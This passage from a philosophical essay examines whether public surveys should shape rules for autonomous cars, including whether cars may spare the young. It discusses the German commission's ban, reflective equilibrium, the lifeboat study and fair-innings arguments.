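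This explanation makes the rule consistent, but it relies on our not knowing who the victims will be, which Broome thought could not justify accepting a death that we know will happen. The dispute about age is then over whether to measure risk now or over a whole life. A car that spares the young raises the risk to everyone who is old today, so it does not reduce everyone's risk equally. Over a whole life, though, it benefits everyone born under the rule. The commission therefore needs to show that people have a claim to equal protection at every moment and not only over a lifetime. The best argument for this is that today's 70-year-olds would face the added risk without having had the rule's protection when they were young.

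The commission would also have to explain why age may count elsewhere. Savulescu and colleagues note that age plays a part in decisions about organ transplants. A defender of the rule could say that a hospital that gives a kidney to a younger patient fails to help the older one, whereas a car kills its victim. This reply works if the car has to swerve towards an old person who was in no danger, but it is less convincing if the car will hit one of two people whatever it does. The commission's members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the only question is how many it can save, and they recommended further study.

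On the evidence so far, the survey does not give the German government a reason to repeal the rule. The preference depends too much on which answers the survey offered, and the strength of the argument about whole lives does not depend on the survey at all. But if a clear majority still wanted cars to spare the young after hearing the case of today's 70-year-olds, the government would owe them a better explanation of the rule than the word "sacrosanct".

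### Do the preferences do any work?

If deliberators use ethical theories to decide which preferences count, collecting preferences may seem pointless. They would ignore a preference that every theory rejects, and if every theory supported it, they would have adopted the policy anyway. In either case the survey makes no difference to the decision, though it might reassure people that they were consulted.

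Public opinion could decide between moral theories when they disagree, but this would give preferences influence only where moral argument has run out, and it doesn't explain why they should have any there. Reflective equilibrium offers a more ambitious answer. On this view, theories have no authority independent of our judgements about cases, since one of the main reasons for rejecting a theory is that it leads to verdicts we can't accept. Hardly anyone can believe that a surgeon may kill a visitor to save five patients, and this counts against any principle that requires it. A convincing principle can also show us that a judgement was a prejudice, so principles and judgements can each correct the other.

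The collective version seems to drop half of this reply. Savulescu and colleagues say their procedure does not adjust theories to fit people's judgements, because it aims to find a justified policy rather than settle disputes in ethical theory. Taken literally, this means we can use theories to correct the public's judgements but not the reverse, so the objection succeeds.

In Savulescu and colleagues' own example, however, ordinary people's judgements helped to overturn a theory's verdict. A strict form of Kantian equality implies that we should toss a coin between saving one person and saving five. In the lifeboat study, only two of 109 participants wanted to do that, and the other 107 chose to save the five. Savulescu and colleagues set the Kantian view aside partly because of this result and partly because few other theories agree with it. A Kantian who takes these judgements seriously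 might look for a version of equality that allows numbers to count. The procedure would be easier to defend if it openly allowed people's judgements to count against a theory.

Critics also say that reflective equilibrium is circular in a different way. People who start with biased judgements may choose principles that fit them, and end up with beliefs that are coherent but still biased. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* answers that considered judgements have some credibility before we compare them with anything else, and that background theories and other people's beliefs help us detect prejudice. This reply is plausible if other people's biases differ from ours, but it is less reassuring about a bias that almost everyone shares, for the same reason that Condorcet's theorem fails in that case.

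Screening judgements before people deliberate can decide the question in advance. If researchers exclude a preference for the young because they regard it as ageism, the deliberators never get to ask whether it is. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, argue that we should assess judgements that may be distorted as part of the process rather than filter them out at the start. That seems right for moral biases. But researchers can exclude answers that change with the order of the questions at the start, because they can recognise this fault without taking sides on age.

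If deliberators keep the preference for the young, they can investigate the reasons for it. Contempt for old people would give no reason to treat 20-year-olds differently from 30-year-olds. A concern for lost years would favour the 20-year-old slightly, and a belief in fair innings would give the two equal priority, since neither has had one. The coin tosses in the lifeboat study suggest that many people don't care about small differences in years, which counts against adding up the years saved. The deliberators could then test a fair-innings principle by asking the public about cases the original survey left out, such as a choice between an 81-year-old and a 95-year-old, who have both had their innings. If people insisted on saving the 81-year-old, either the principle or their judgement would have to change.

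Savulescu and colleagues accept that people who start from different judgements are unlikely to reach the same reflective equilibrium. One society might start with a strong respect for age and another with a strong concern for lost years of life, and each might make its judgements and principles consistent with each other. Neither could then show by this method alone that the other was mistaken. If they shared a road network, they would still need one rule for the cars and a fair way to choose it.
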